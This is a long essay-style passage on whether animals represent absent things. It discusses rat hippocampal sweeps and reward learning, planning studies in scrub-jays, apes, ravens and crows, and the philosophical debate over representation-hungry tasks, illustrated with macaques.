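Several teams have used electrical stimulation to cut off ripples as soon as they begin. As Pfeiffer and Foster summarise the results, ripples during sleep contribute to learning, while ripples in waking rats contribute to working memory but not to reference memory. Working memory is for information that changes from trial to trial, such as which arm the rat visited last, and reference memory is for information that stays the same. This is good evidence that rats use ripples for something. But the stimulation cuts off every ripple, whatever path it contains, so the rats may have done badly for reasons unrelated to what any particular replay contained. The results are also evidence about replay, not theta sweeps.

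Coulter and colleagues mention experiments in which artificially activating a remote representation was enough to produce the behaviour associated with it. These experiments come closer to showing that what is represented affects behaviour, because the behaviour depended on which representation the researchers activated. But they don't show that the activity has the same effect when it arises naturally.

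Coulter's equipment would allow a more selective test. It decodes the represented place every six milliseconds, so it could interrupt activity only when that activity represents the left arm. If rats use the represented place to choose, this should cause more mistakes when the left arm is correct than when the right arm is. Interrupting the same number of events at random should affect accuracy equally for both arms.

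### Learning with and without a model

A rat could do well in many mazes without anticipating any particular outcome. Researchers who study learning from reward distinguish two methods. *Model-free* learning stores a single value for each action and adjusts it after each result:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and the term in brackets is the *prediction error*. *Model-based* learning stores what each action leads to and works out the value when it is needed:

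value of an action = Σ (probability of each outcome × what that outcome is worth now)

Suppose the left arm of a maze always contains chocolate, worth 10 to a hungry rat, and the right arm contains plain pellets, worth 6. With enough practice, both model-based and model-free learning give the left arm a value of 10 and the right arm a value of 6, so the rat goes left. One day the rat eats so much chocolate before the session that more chocolate is worth only 2. A model-based rat immediately goes right, because it predicts chocolate on the left and no longer wants it. A model-free rat still has a stored value of 10 for the left arm. If the learning rate α is 0.2, successive visits to the left arm lower that value to 8.4, 7.1, 6.1 and then 5.3, so the rat prefers the right arm only after four visits.

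The model-free rat expects a good result on the left, but its stored value is the same whether that result is chocolate or anything else worth 10. If an experimenter replaced the chocolate with banana that the rat liked equally well, the prediction error would be zero. A model-based rat could notice the change because it had predicted chocolate. Only model-based learning predicts specific outcomes, so it is better evidence of a representation of something absent.

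Miłkowski, drawing on van der Meer and Redish, treats sweeps as part of a model-based method. The place cells indicate where an arm leads, much as an emulator predicts the result of a motor command. A second area, the *ventral striatum*, then evaluates what the rat would find there, given its current needs. Some neurons in this area respond both to a reward and to cues that predict it, which suits them to this role. However, rats can learn in both ways, and a sweep up an arm does not by itself show which method a rat is using. A rat could sweep up the left arm and then look up a stored value for it. The test with the unwanted chocolate would help to decide between the two methods, particularly if sweeps up the left arm preceded the rat's first decision to go right.

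### How a prediction could be false for a rat

Miłkowski uses the rat to explain how a state in the brain could be true or false, which is more than being useful to the rat or informative to a scientist. The argument has five steps:

1. At a junction, the rat's place cells generate an expectation about where an arm leads, and this becomes linked to an expected reward.
2. The expectation changes what the rat is ready to do, for example by making a left turn more likely.
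3. When the rat reaches the end of the arm, its ventral striatum compares the expected reward with the actual one.
4. If they differ, an error signal corrects the expectation that the rat will use next time.
5. The expectation can therefore turn out false by the rat's own test. It has *satisfaction conditions*, the conditions that have to hold for it to be true.

Miłkowski acknowledges gaps in the evidence. In particular, little is known about how an expectation becomes linked to a specific action, and the second step depends on that link.

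The fifth step relies on system-detectable error, a requirement that Watt's governor did not meet. The idea comes from the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who argued for it in the 1990s. In the version that Miłkowski describes, one action presupposes that another has succeeded. A rat that turns left and then lowers its head to lick presupposes that the turn has brought it to the chocolate. If it licks a bare floor, it discovers through its own action that the presupposition was false, without an outside observer having to compare its brain with the maze.

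Miłkowski describes two other ways a system could detect an error. It could compare independent sources of information and find that they disagree, as when food looks fresh but smells rotten. Or it could check a prediction against its outcome, as the rat in the five steps does.

### The Hard Problem of Content

The argument is a reply to Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who in a 2013 book challenged anyone who attributes content to simple minds. A tree's rings correlate with its age, but they aren't a claim about its age that could be wrong. The firing of place cells likewise correlates with the rat's location. Hutto and Myin ask how to explain, using only facts that natural science recognises, what turns such a correlation into content that can be true or false. They call this the *Hard Problem of Content*, and they think nobody has solved it. In their view, animals have minds without content,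 and so do people when they aren't engaged in anything linguistic.

Miłkowski agrees that correlation isn't content, and he thinks similarity isn't either. On his account, content arises when a system uses a state to control what it does and then evaluates whether that control was right. Tree rings don't have content in this sense, because the tree doesn't use them to control anything or check them.

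Hutto also objects that content never has any causal effect. When the ventral striatum compares an expected reward with an actual one, the effect on behaviour depends on how fast certain neurons fire. If the same neurons fired at the same rates but their firing meant something else, or nothing, the rat would behave the same way. The neurons' physical properties therefore seem to explain the behaviour in full.

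Miłkowski answers that two different facts need explaining. A computer's hardware and software explain why certain pixels appear on a screen, but to explain why those pixels form true or meaningful sentences, one has to mention what the writer wanted to say. Miłkowski also asks why anyone would correct a typing error if content made no difference.

The person at the keyboard is a poor example for this purpose, because that person can use language, and Hutto and Myin accept that language users have thoughts with content. The argument therefore depends on the rat alone. Miłkowski points out that one can explain the rat's behaviour as learning where to find chocolate, and that a description of signals passing between brain areas would leave out why the rat goes towards chocolate at all. Hutto could reply that the explanation in terms of learning needs only the vehicle, the chocolate and the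 rat's history of rewards.

A better answer, though Miłkowski does not rely on it, is that an explanation in terms of content covers what different rats have in common. Two rats that have learned the same maze will have different neurons for the left arm, firing at different rates. Both will go left, and both will change their behaviour if the chocolate moves. Each has a state that fits the maze and uses that state to find the food. Someone who knew only about the individual neurons would have two separate explanations and would miss this pattern. That is a reason to keep content in the explanation, which is arguably all a scientist needs, even though it doesn't give content any causal power beyond that of the vehicle.

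### Whether a mismatch signal is enough

Miłkowski holds that detecting a mismatch is not enough for content. He describes a robot that uses a standard error-detecting code to check its stored data for accidental changes. The code can detect that a digit has changed even if the digits aren't about anything. A mismatch bears on content only if the compared states specify a target and the system uses them to deal with that target.

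Model-free learning is a harder case because its prediction error does guide behaviour. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that even this basic kind of learning involves representation. If so, the content is minimal, something like "this action will turn out well", and does not specify the chocolate or the left arm. A rat that learned only in this way would detect its errors without representing any particular absent thing.

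Sweeps raise the opposite difficulty, because they seem to have rich content about places, but the mismatch Miłkowski describes concerns the reward. Suppose a rat's place cells sweep up the left arm to the well, and the rat follows and finds the well empty. Its expectation of chocolate was false, but the sweep was accurate, since the arm did lead to the well. The error signal therefore tests what the rat expected to find, but not the path its place cells traced. Sweeps up an arm the rat doesn't enter aren't tested at all, and at a fork these may be half of all sweeps.

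Some errors also produce no mismatch. Miłkowski notes that rats can confuse two places with the same shape. If an experimenter moved a rat to an identical maze in another room, with chocolate in the same arm, everything would turn out as the rat expected. Yet its place cells would presumably represent the first maze, which would be a mistake. We can call it a mistake only if we already know that the cells stand for the first maze, and we can't learn that from the absence of a mismatch. We might learn it instead from where the cells acquired their place fields, much as Bechtel suggests for models taken offline.

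A mismatch signal can make a representation correctable without determining what it represents. The case for content in rats is strongest for the expectation of a particular reward. The case for sweeps would be as strong if rats could also detect errors about the path. An experimenter could test this by bending the end of a familiar arm to the other side while leaving its length and its chocolate unchanged. The reward would arrive on time and in the usual amount, so it would produce no error. If the next sweeps up that arm followed the new bend, the rat would have corrected its record of the path. A burst of error-related activity when the rat first reached the bend would be evidence that it had compared the arm with what its place cells had led it to expect, rather than just overwriting the old pattern.

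## Scrub-jays, apes and ravens preparing for later needs

A rat at a fork is usually hungry, and the chocolate it may be looking ahead to is only seconds away. People also act for needs they don't have yet, for example by buying bread for breakfast just after eating a large dinner. According to the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, which the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis set out in 1997, only humans can do this. On this view, other animals may do things that help them later, but they are following a fixed pattern of behaviour or responding to a current need.

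Preparing for a future need is a harder test than responding to a hidden object. The mouse that watched a cat walk behind a shed could rely on a lasting trace of what it saw, and it already wanted to avoid the cat. A jay that is full in the evening has little desire for food and no trace of tomorrow's hunger, which hasn't happened yet. It would have to work out tomorrow's need from what it knows about other mornings.

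### Jays that store food for breakfast

Western scrub-jays belong to the crow family and hide, or *cache*, spare food. In 2007, Raby and colleagues tested whether they cache for a morning when they will be hungry. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. On six mornings, each jay spent two hours in one of two rooms. One room always had food and the other never did. *A meal plan for birds* (Science News Explores) explains that the researchers ground up the food so that the jays couldn't store any. On the sixth evening, the jays received whole pine nuts and could cache in both rooms for the first time. The eight jays put most of their nuts in the room that never had food in the morning.

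In a second experiment, the jays got breakfast in both rooms, but always one food in one room and a different food in the other. When they could cache both foods, they preferred to put each food in the room where it had not been served. They had only one chance to cache in each experiment, so they could not have learned from earlier caches that this was useful.

The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested a simpler explanation, which Amodio and colleagues call *compensatory caching*. Jays may just tend to store each food where they haven't found it before. This would spread out their supplies and protect them from thieves that raid one place or one kind of food. A jay with this tendency would pass both tests without anticipating what will happen the next morning.

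Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which planning and compensatory caching should produce opposite results. Eurasian jays visited three rooms in rotation over nine days and found food on every other day. For jays that found food on the first day, the schedule was:

| Room | Days visited | Visits with food | Next visit due | Food due then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 7 | 2 of 3 | Day 10 | No |
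| 2 | 2, 5, 8 | 1 of 3 | Day 11 | Yes |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9 | 2 of 3 | Day 12 | No |

The six jays tested showed no consistent preference for any room. They would have cached most in room 2 if they were compensating for past shortages, and in room 1, and perhaps room 3, if they were planning. When Amodio and colleagues compared several statistical models, the model with an even spread across the rooms had a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for compensatory caching and 0.002 for planning.

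This is weak evidence against planning in jays generally, because each jay had only one test and had to combine two overlapping cycles to plan correctly, whereas the rooms in Raby's experiment never changed. Raby's result may not be reliable either. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) notes that it did not replicate in Canada jays, another species that caches food.

### Wanting one food now and another later

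*Outcome devaluation* is a general way to test whether an animal acts because it predicts a particular result. It has three steps:

1. The animal learns that one action produces food A and another produces food B.
2. The experimenter lets it eat A until it wants no more. This mostly reduces its desire for A and not for B, an effect called *specific satiety*.
3. The animal chooses between the two actions but receives neither food.

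If the animal immediately prefers the action for B, it must have linked each action to a specific food and not just to a good result. Experimenters withhold the food in the third step because the animal could otherwise learn during the test that A had become less rewarding. The rat that has eaten too much chocolate, in the comparison of model-free and model-based learning, faces a similar test. Scrub-jays seem to pass a version of it. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson report in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* that the jays search less for cached foods that have lost their value.

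In the standard test, the animal wants the same food when it acts and when the food would arrive. To test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, an experimenter has to make the animal's present and future desires differ. Let v(f, m) be the value of food f to an animal in motivational state m. An animal that acts only on present desire chooses the food with the highest v(f, m_now), while one that acts for a future need chooses the food with the highest v(f, m_later).

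In a second study from 2007, Correia, Dickinson and Clayton made scrub-jays' present and future desires differ. They let the jays fill up on one food and then cache both that food and another. Before the jays recovered their caches, the researchers fed some of them the first food again and the rest the second food. Jays fed the second food would therefore want the first food at recovery, although they had little desire for it when caching. According to Amodio and colleagues, these jays preferred to cache the food they would need later.

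Suddendorf and Corballis disputed this reading of the data. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* reports their objection that the jays did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable.

The result as reported also has a simpler explanation, which Amodio and colleagues call the *mnemonic association hypothesis*. When a jay recovers its caches and enjoys one of the foods, it may remember caching that food there and become more likely to do so again. This could explain the jays' choices in the second and third caching sessions, after they had recovered food once. It can't explain Raby's results, because those jays never recovered anything before the test. Compensatory caching explains Raby's results but not Correia's. Explaining both without planning therefore takes two mechanisms instead of one, but both are simple and an animal could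 easily have both.

Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, built a computer model that combines similar mechanisms. Simulated jays have a separate hunger level for each food, a memory of what they cached where and how long ago, and a tendency to cache each food at each site. Two rules change this tendency:

- It slowly increases for any food the jay is hungry for while the site is available.
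- It increases when the jay recovers good food there, and decreases when the food has gone or spoiled.

The first rule is enough to explain Raby's experiment. Under this rule, a jay that spends hungry mornings in one room becomes more likely to cache there, without predicting another hungry morning. The second rule explains the experiments in which jays recover their caches.

Brea and colleagues compared the model with the results of 28 experiments. It reproduced the main statistical result in about half of them when it simulated as many birds as the experiments had used, and in 85% to 90% when it simulated ten times as many. A rival model, in which jays replay past events to predict what will happen to a cache, did no better. But the researchers adjusted the settings separately for each experiment, and the models fitted less well when one group of settings had to cover all 28. The simulations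 show that jays could produce these results without foresight, but they don't establish whether real jays do so.

The simulated jays still need inner states about absent things. When a simulated jay sees a tray, it recalls the food it hid there and how long ago it hid it. Versions of the model without this memory did much worse on cache-recovery experiments. If real jays work like the model, there is a good case that they represent hidden food, even if they never represent tomorrow's hunger.

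### Apes that carry a tool back

Jays naturally cache food, so researchers have also used tasks that animals are unlikely to be predisposed to perform. Many derive from the psychologist Endel Tulving's *spoon test*, which is based on a story about a girl who dreams of a party where she can't eat the pudding because she has no spoon. The next night, she takes a spoon to bed. To pass the test, an animal has to collect a tool in one place for a problem it will face later in another.

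In *Apes save tools for future use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) gave bonobos and orangutans such a test. Scientific American reports that five apes of each species first learned to get a fruit treat from an apparatus with a tool. The researchers then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose from one suitable tool and three unsuitable ones. The ape went to a waiting room while they cleared away whatever it had left behind. When it returned, it could use the apparatus only if it had brought back the suitable tool.

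The apes saved suitable tools more often than the researchers' baseline predicted, with delays of 1 hour and then 14 hours. In a third experiment, they succeeded without seeing the apparatus when they chose. A fourth experiment tested whether they carried tools simply because doing so had been followed by a reward. Apes that returned with the right tool received food without using it. Lind (2018) reports in *What can associative learning do for planning?* that they brought it back only 2 times out of 16. Science News' *Mental Leap* gives a different account of the control, in which the researchers repeatedly showed the apes grapes and then took them away, so there was no reason to carry the tool.

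Mulcahy and Call concluded that the apes had planned. Lind objects that the connection between tool and food was less clear in the fourth experiment, so the apes may just have found it harder to learn. The first three experiments also don't test the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis directly, because an ape that likes grapes probably wants them when it chooses the tool. It may be acting on a present desire that it can only satisfy later.

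### Ravens that save a stone or a bottle cap

In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) tested five hand-raised ravens on two tasks, with four birds in each. In one, the ravens could use a stone to open a box of food. In the other, they could trade a bottle-cap token with a person for food. Wild ravens don't usually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter.

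The ravens first practised each task and learned that certain other objects didn't open the box. Before the first test trial, they saw the baited box, or a person asking for the token, but had nothing to use. An hour later, in another place, they chose from a tray with the useful item and three useless ones. The box or the person came back 15 minutes after that. A second experiment extended this delay to 17 hours. In a third, the tray also held a small treat that the ravens could eat at once, and a fourth kept the treat but removed the delay.

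| Experiment | Stone | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | Chosen in 50 of 56 trials | Chosen 143 of 144 times |
| 17-hour delay | Chosen and used in 89% of trials | Chosen and used in 96% of trials |
| 15-minute delay, with treat | Chosen in 74% of trials | Chosen in 73% of trials |
| No delay, with treat | Chosen in 100% of trials | Chosen in 100% of trials |

When the tray held a treat but no useful item, the ravens always took the treat. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that the ravens planned, because the birds chose correctly on all eight of their first trials and so had not formed a habit during the tests. They also note that the birds gave up the treat more readily when the better reward was closer, which the birds should not have done if they valued the stone and token only for their own sake.

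Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf replied in 2017 that this second possibility remained open, since each item might have gained value from the rewards that followed it. The ravens also never had to consider which problem was coming, because the same item was correct throughout a task. *Great apes can defer exchange*, an earlier study of token exchange, similarly conceded that after so much training its apes might have chosen the item because it was a "heavily reinforced stimulus".

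### How a tool can gain value without a plan

Lind tested this possibility with a model that combines two familiar kinds of learning. The animal learns how good an action is, and also how good it is to encounter a particular thing. Suppose it perceives S, does B, and then perceives S′. The model makes these changes:

Δv(S→B) = α [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here v is the stored value of doing B in response to S, w is the learned value of a thing, u is its inborn value, such as the taste of food, and α is the learning rate. The term w accounts for *conditioned reinforcement*, as when a clicker-trained rabbit works just to hear a click because food has often followed clicks.

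This example of a raven learning to barter uses Lind's settings of α = 0.2, a food value of 6 and a starting value of 1 for every action, and assumes that the sight of the trader initially has a value of 0. On the first trial, taking the token leads only to the trader, so the value of taking it falls to 0.8. The raven then trades the token and eats, which raises the trader's value to 1.2. On the second trial, taking the token leads to a trader with a value of 1.2, so the value of taking it rises to 0.88. The value of taking the token reaches 1.9 after five trials, 3.1 after eight and almost 6 after 35.

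The raven then chooses each item with a probability that depends on these values:

P(item) = e^v(item) / Σ e^v

where the sum covers everything on the tray. Five unrewarded experiences with the useless objects reduce the value of taking them to about 0.33. After 35 training trials, the raven picks the token 99% of the time, as the real ravens did. With about eight training trials, it picks the stone 85% of the time, compared with 89% for the real ravens. (This simplified calculation leaves out small costs and any learning during the tests, which Lind's full simulation includes.)

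The token has a high value for the raven, but the raven has stored nothing about what trading will bring. This answers the argument from first trials, because the value comes from training. This account also partly answers the argument from delay. In Lind's simulation, choosing the correct item leads to food every time without a delay but only every second time with one, so the ravens should do better without a delay. They also did the experiment without a delay last, after the most practice.

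Lind's model also reproduces other patterns, such as the finding that the ravens did better than the apes, which had less training and no practice with the useless objects. When Lind removed w, the learned value of a stimulus, from the model, simulated animals never learned to prefer the useful item, and simulated ravens increasingly took the treat instead.

The model does not fit the data perfectly. The treat tempted real ravens away from the token more than it did simulated ones, and in the fourth ape experiment simulated apes brought back the tool more often than real apes did. The model also assumes that the animals already know how to hold objects, move between rooms and deal with the experimenters, and that any tool they choose is available after the delay. So it explains why an ape picks up the right tool, but not why it keeps the tool for 14 hours and carries it back. Ravens often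 cache objects, which might explain why they kept theirs, but the apes' behaviour needs more explanation.

### Crows with three useful tools

In the ape and raven tests, only one item on offer had ever been useful. A study of children suggests that this makes the tests too easy. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes the study, in which children saw a problem and then chose between two objects. Both objects had been rewarding, but only one would solve the problem. Children under five chose at random, although they remembered the problem.

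Boeckle's team, which included Taylor and Suddendorf, two of the raven study's critics, gave crows a similar choice. The crows learned to use a stick to get food from a tube, a stone to collapse a platform and a hook to work a food dispenser. They then practised a sequence with the tube alone. They saw the tube for a minute, waited five minutes in the next compartment, then chose from a tray that held all three tools, a ball and a piece of food. Ten minutes later they returned to the tube.

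In the test, the crows saw the platform and the dispenser on alternate trials. A crow that chose the tool with the most recent rewards would have taken the stick. Of the four crows that reached this stage, one chose correctly in 9 of 10 trials, two in 7 and one in 3. Since the crows never took the ball or the food, they may effectively have been choosing among three items, but even then 7 out of 10 is significantly better than chance.

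Lind's model, which gives each tool a single fixed value, can't explain this because the best tool changed from trial to trial. But a crow could have learned to associate the platform with the stone and the dispenser with the hook. Seeing the platform would then make it favour the stone for the next few minutes, whether or not it expected to see the platform again. This explanation still requires a lasting state that depends on which device the crow saw, but that state could be a memory of that device. The children's failure counts slightly against this explanation, since remembering a problem did not by itself lead them to the right object.

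Boeckle and colleagues suggest removing or destroying the device in front of the crow before it chooses. A crow that is looking ahead should then take the food, while one that has only learned to link the platform with the stone should still take the stone. *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which crows needed one tool to get another, with each stage out of sight of the others. The crows had to keep track of more absent things at once, but the experiment doesn't show whether they were acting for a future need or a present one.

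Recent work has not settled the dispute. *Sequences and animal intelligence* (2025) attributes another apparently sophisticated result, crows' production of nested symbol sequences, to associations between neighbouring symbols. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (2025) accepts that some animals prepare for future events but notes that researchers still debate whether the animals mentally represent those events.

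### How far behaviour can separate the two

Behaviour can rule out particular kinds of learned value. The ravens' preference for tokens over treats rules out learning that reinforces only actions followed immediately by food, and the crows' changing choices rule out one fixed value per tool. A critic can answer each result by proposing another association, such as a separate value for each tool after each device. This reply is reasonable if the animal has had the experience to learn that association, so the best tests combine facts that the animal has never experienced together.

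With tokens, a test of this kind could also separate present from future desire. Ravens could learn that a blue token can be exchanged for meat and a red one for cheese, two foods they like equally. In separate sessions without bartering, they would learn that they can always eat as much meat as they want in the east room and as much cheese as they want in the west room. On the test day, a hungry raven would see a trader waiting beyond the feeding area of one room, choose one token, and then enter that room, where it would eat before it could trade.

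Neither learned values nor present hunger would give the raven a reason to prefer either token. If the east room simply reminded it of meat, it should take the blue token. Only a raven that expected to be tired of meat by the time it could trade should take red before the east room and blue before the west. A tendency to spread food around could produce the same choices, but only if it extended to tokens. Each raven's first trial would matter most, because after that it could learn which token had been the better choice.

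Success would be good evidence that the raven predicts a specific outcome and what it will want then. It would not show whether the raven imagines the later meal or combines the facts in some other way. Similarly, the two models of caching jays work differently inside but fit the existing experiments about equally well. To tell such mechanisms apart, researchers would need to record the bird's brain activity as it chooses.

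## Macaques avoiding fights: whether absent targets require representations

Critics of the jay and raven experiments question particular results, but some philosophers question whether acting on something absent shows that an animal has an internal representation of it, as all such experiments assume. Much of their debate starts from an example that Clark and Toribio's *Doing without representing?* (1994) took from research on macaques.

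When macaques fight, the support of a high-ranking female often decides who wins, and such females tend to support monkeys that groom them. A macaque therefore benefits from avoiding fights with a rival that has groomed one of these females. Macaques often avoid rivals they have seen grooming such a female, and they keep avoiding them long after the grooming has ended.

### The argument from the macaques

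Clark and Toribio's reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. A macaque that avoids such a rival is acting on grooming that is over and on help that the female might give in a fight that hasn't started.
2. Neither of these sends the macaque any signal at the time.
3. The macaque must have the information anyway, because its behaviour fits the facts.
4. If the information isn't coming from outside, the macaque presumably carries it inside, as representations of past grooming and of the group's ranks.

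They call tasks of this kind *representation-hungry*, meaning that the target is either absent or abstract. An *absent* target sends no signal that the agent can rely on. Facchin gives the example of tomorrow morning's coffee. Someone buying beans for it today can see the shelves, but the coffee doesn't exist yet. An *abstract* target does send signals, but they are too varied or too noisy for the agent to use directly. The pope's belongings are abstract because a ring, a robe and a staff look nothing alike. Numbers, which are abstract in the ordinary sense, count as absent here because they send no signals at all. The macaque can see the rival, but the grooming and the female's help are absent, and rank is arguably abstract.

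Clark and Toribio say only that there is a "prima facie" need for representations here. They allow that such tasks "might all succumb to some unexpected, representation-free, kind of explanation". They object that anti-representationalists generalised too quickly from robots and governors.

### A claim of necessity or a challenge

Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, take the argument to make a stronger claim, that thinking about absent or abstract things requires representations just because those things are absent or abstract. Facchin attributes a similar reading to the philosopher Farid Zahnoun, and replies that Clark and Toribio issued an empirical challenge. Clark and Toribio's own text supports Facchin. But the stronger claim has defenders. Degenaar and Myin quote later authors who use the notion of representation-hunger to argue that doing without representations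 "faces insuperable difficulties".

One coherent case of dealing with something absent without a representation would refute the argument if it is read as a claim of necessity, but answering it as a challenge requires explaining how real animals do this.

Degenaar and Myin offer a case of the first kind. A woman has to walk round a sideboard every time she crosses her hallway. One day someone removes it, but she is distracted or the lights are off, and she walks the same curve as before. If she avoided the sideboard without representing it while it was there, she doesn't start to represent it just because it has gone, since the same processes produce the same walk in both cases.

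This refutes the idea that absence alone turns a state into a representation, but it is less damaging to the idea that absence can be evidence of one. The woman would have walked the same curve whether or not anyone had moved the sideboard, whereas macaques that had seen different rivals grooming the female would avoid different monkeys, even if they now faced the same scene. An inner state has to account for that difference, though it need not be a representation.

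Degenaar and Myin make a similar case about abstract targets. Clark had argued in 1997 that an agent must first convert the varied signals into one common inner state, which then stands for the abstract property. Degenaar and Myin answer that many different causes can have one effect without the effect representing them. A hand, a puff of air or a magnet can move a small piece of iron, and the movement represents none of them. Facchin takes an example from the philosopher William Ramsey, in which the firing rate of a car's spark plugs responds to many combinations of pedal positions and cruise-control settings. Convergence on one effect is clearly not enough for representation. But a state that a macaque used to deal with rank would differ from the iron's movement, which nothing uses to deal with its causes. Degenaar and Myin accept that one could argue for representation from this wider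 role, but they reply that the argument would then no longer depend on the property being abstract.

They also anticipate an attempt to settle the matter by definition. One could stipulate that any ability to deal with absent things is representational, and that every inner state involved in it is therefore a representation. In that case no discovery about the brain could count for or against representations. Nor could representations explain the ability, since inner states would count as representations only because they were involved in it.

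### Information in the surroundings

Facchin finds a gap in the argument even when it is treated only as a challenge. A target that sends no signal may have left traces elsewhere, or someone may have put up a sign about it. Step 4 therefore needs the further premise that when a target doesn't supply the information an agent needs, the rest of the environment generally doesn't either. Facchin calls this the *informational unavailability presupposition*.

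Facchin argues against this premise with the example of Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa Airport and wants to see Milan's cathedral, about 60 kilometres away. It is her first visit, so she can't be following a map of the city in her head. She takes a train and then the metro, and finds her way using signs, wall maps, her phone or help from people she asks. The cathedral is absent for nearly the whole journey, but she always has enough information about how to reach it.

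Facchin adds many other cases to show that Benedetta's is typical. Besides spiders that scan a route and microbes that respond to early cues, they include these:

| Agent | Absent or abstract target | Where the information is | What the agent still contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benedetta | The cathedral | Signs, maps and other people | A destination and the ability to read |
| Bartender | Drinks ordered a few minutes ago | Glasses lined up in the order of the drinks | Knowledge of which drink goes in which glass |
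| Wasp | Its own earlier visit to a place | A chemical mark it left there | A response to the mark |
| Robot in a T-shaped maze | The correct turn | Its position relative to the walls | A way of steering that depends on its position |
| Sonar network | Whether an echo comes from a rock or a mine | The echo | Connection strengths set by training |

The wasps and robots are the best cases. Some wasps don't need to remember where they have searched, because they can detect their own marks. The robots have no memory store. One could solve such a maze, for example, if a light on the left drew it towards the left wall and it then followed that wall round the corner. An experimenter could test this by moving the robot to the right-hand wall after the light went out. If the robot was relying on its position instead of a memory of the light, it should now turn right.

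The sonar network shows something different. Its target is abstract, because no single feature of an echo distinguishes mines from rocks. The version Facchin describes, from work by Gorman and Sejnowski in 1988, connects its inputs directly to its outputs. In a simple network of this type, the decision depends on a weighted sum:

score = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here each s is the strength of the echo in one frequency band, each w is the weight of a connection, b is a constant, and a score above zero means "mine". Facchin argues that the network has no place for an inner representation, because the weights don't change with the input, whereas a tracking state would, and no single weight corresponds to a single thing in the world. That may be right. But the weights determine which differences between echoes matter, and they were set by training on examples that are no longer present. The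 echo contains enough information to separate mines from rocks only for a network with suitable weights.

### What signs leave unexplained

The last column of the table raises the obvious objection that signs alone don't explain how Benedetta follows those to the metro and ignores those to the toilets. Facchin replies that this is a question about her inner workings, which someone who only wants to refute the presupposition doesn't have to answer. He adds that selecting information need not involve representations. A female cricket finds a male by his song, and a robot cricket that Barbara Webb described in 1994 does the same. Neither has to pick out the song from other sounds, because its body is in effect deaf to them.

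The cricket is a poor model for Benedetta because it always responds to the same signal. Suppose a second traveller, also new to Milan, steps off the same train and wants to see the football stadium. Both travellers see the same signs but take different metro trains. The signs can't explain the difference, so unless the travellers have written their destinations down, something inside them must differ.

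Facchin also warns that if an agent needs a representation to select information, it needs another to select that representation, and so on. This regress shows that some selection must happen without consulting a representation, but not that all selection does. Benedetta's goal could make her more responsive to signs with "Duomo" on them even if no further state selects that goal.

The surroundings can greatly reduce how much an agent has to store internally, sometimes to little more than a destination, but Benedetta still can't see her destination.

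### Dreaming and recall

A sleeping person who dreams of a house gets no information about it from the bedroom. Facchin acknowledges that dreaming seems very hard to explain without representations, but sets it aside as exceptional because people don't usually think in such passive and uninformative conditions. He treats unprompted memories in much the same way. The presupposition is a general claim, so a few exceptional cases aren't enough to support it.

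However, Clark and Toribio don't need a premise that holds in general. They were objecting to the claim that no cognition involves representations, and a few unexplained exceptions are enough to make that claim premature. They need only show that some agents sometimes deal with absent things when the environment supplies no information. Experimenters have arranged such conditions, for example with mice that ran to a remembered shelter in complete darkness. Facchin says he isn't defending the claim that there are no representations, but the challenge to people who do defend it remains, at least for these cases.

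Degenaar and Myin deal with imagery more directly. If seeing a house is a matter of exploring it with the eyes and body, without building an inner picture, then imagining the house could be a partial and mostly hidden repetition of that exploration. People who imagine an object tend to make some of the eye movements they would make when looking at it, and random eye movements disrupt the image. On this view, imagery involves representations only if perception does.

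In this account of seeing, however, the viewer needs no picture of the house because the house itself supplies the next view when the eyes move. In imagination nothing outside supplies the next view, so absence does make a difference. Degenaar and Myin could say that a practised sequence of eye movements is enough, and it might be for reliving a familiar walk through the rooms. But people can also answer new questions about a house they remember, such as whether a ladder would reach the bathroom window from the shed roof, and a practised sequence would not contain the answer.

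### What the macaques may have learned

Facchin writes that monkeys that get on well forage and sleep near each other, and that monkeys often display dominance so clearly that untrained people can recognise it. (The study he cites for this is a master's thesis on vervet monkeys, a different species.) On his account, a macaque could therefore see who is dominant and who keeps company with whom, and come to associate a rival with a powerful female.

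If the female is sitting beside the rival, the macaque can see the danger and doesn't need to remember it. If she is elsewhere, the macaque has to rely on an association it formed earlier. That association is inside the macaque, so the environment isn't supplying the information at the time. Unless the rival's own manner reveals the alliance, the macaques don't support Facchin's case against the presupposition. They could still show that something simpler than a record of grooming is enough.

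One simple possibility is that wariness spreads from the female to the monkeys she is seen with. Let v(F) be the observer's wariness of the female and v(R) its wariness of the rival. Each time the observer sees them together,

new v(R) = v(R) + α [v(F) − v(R)]

where α is a learning rate. With α = 0.2, v(F) = 10 and an initial v(R) of 2, the observer's wariness of the rival rises to 3.6, then 4.9, then 5.9. If it challenges only monkeys with a value below 5, it stops challenging this one after the third grooming session. The value lasts, so the avoidance does too. It doesn't record that any grooming took place or predict that the female will help.

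Researchers could test this by adapting the devaluation experiments on rats. Suppose the observer watches another female defeat the high-ranking one and take her place while the rival is away and can't see the fight. Under the simple rule, the observer's wariness of the rival stays at 5.9. If the observer has connected the rival's strength with the female's support, it should challenge the rival the next time they meet. A defender of the associative explanation could say that seeing the rival reminds the observer of the female, who is no longer frightening. But then a state specific to an absent female is guiding the observer's behaviour, which is close to what Clark and Toribio had in mind.

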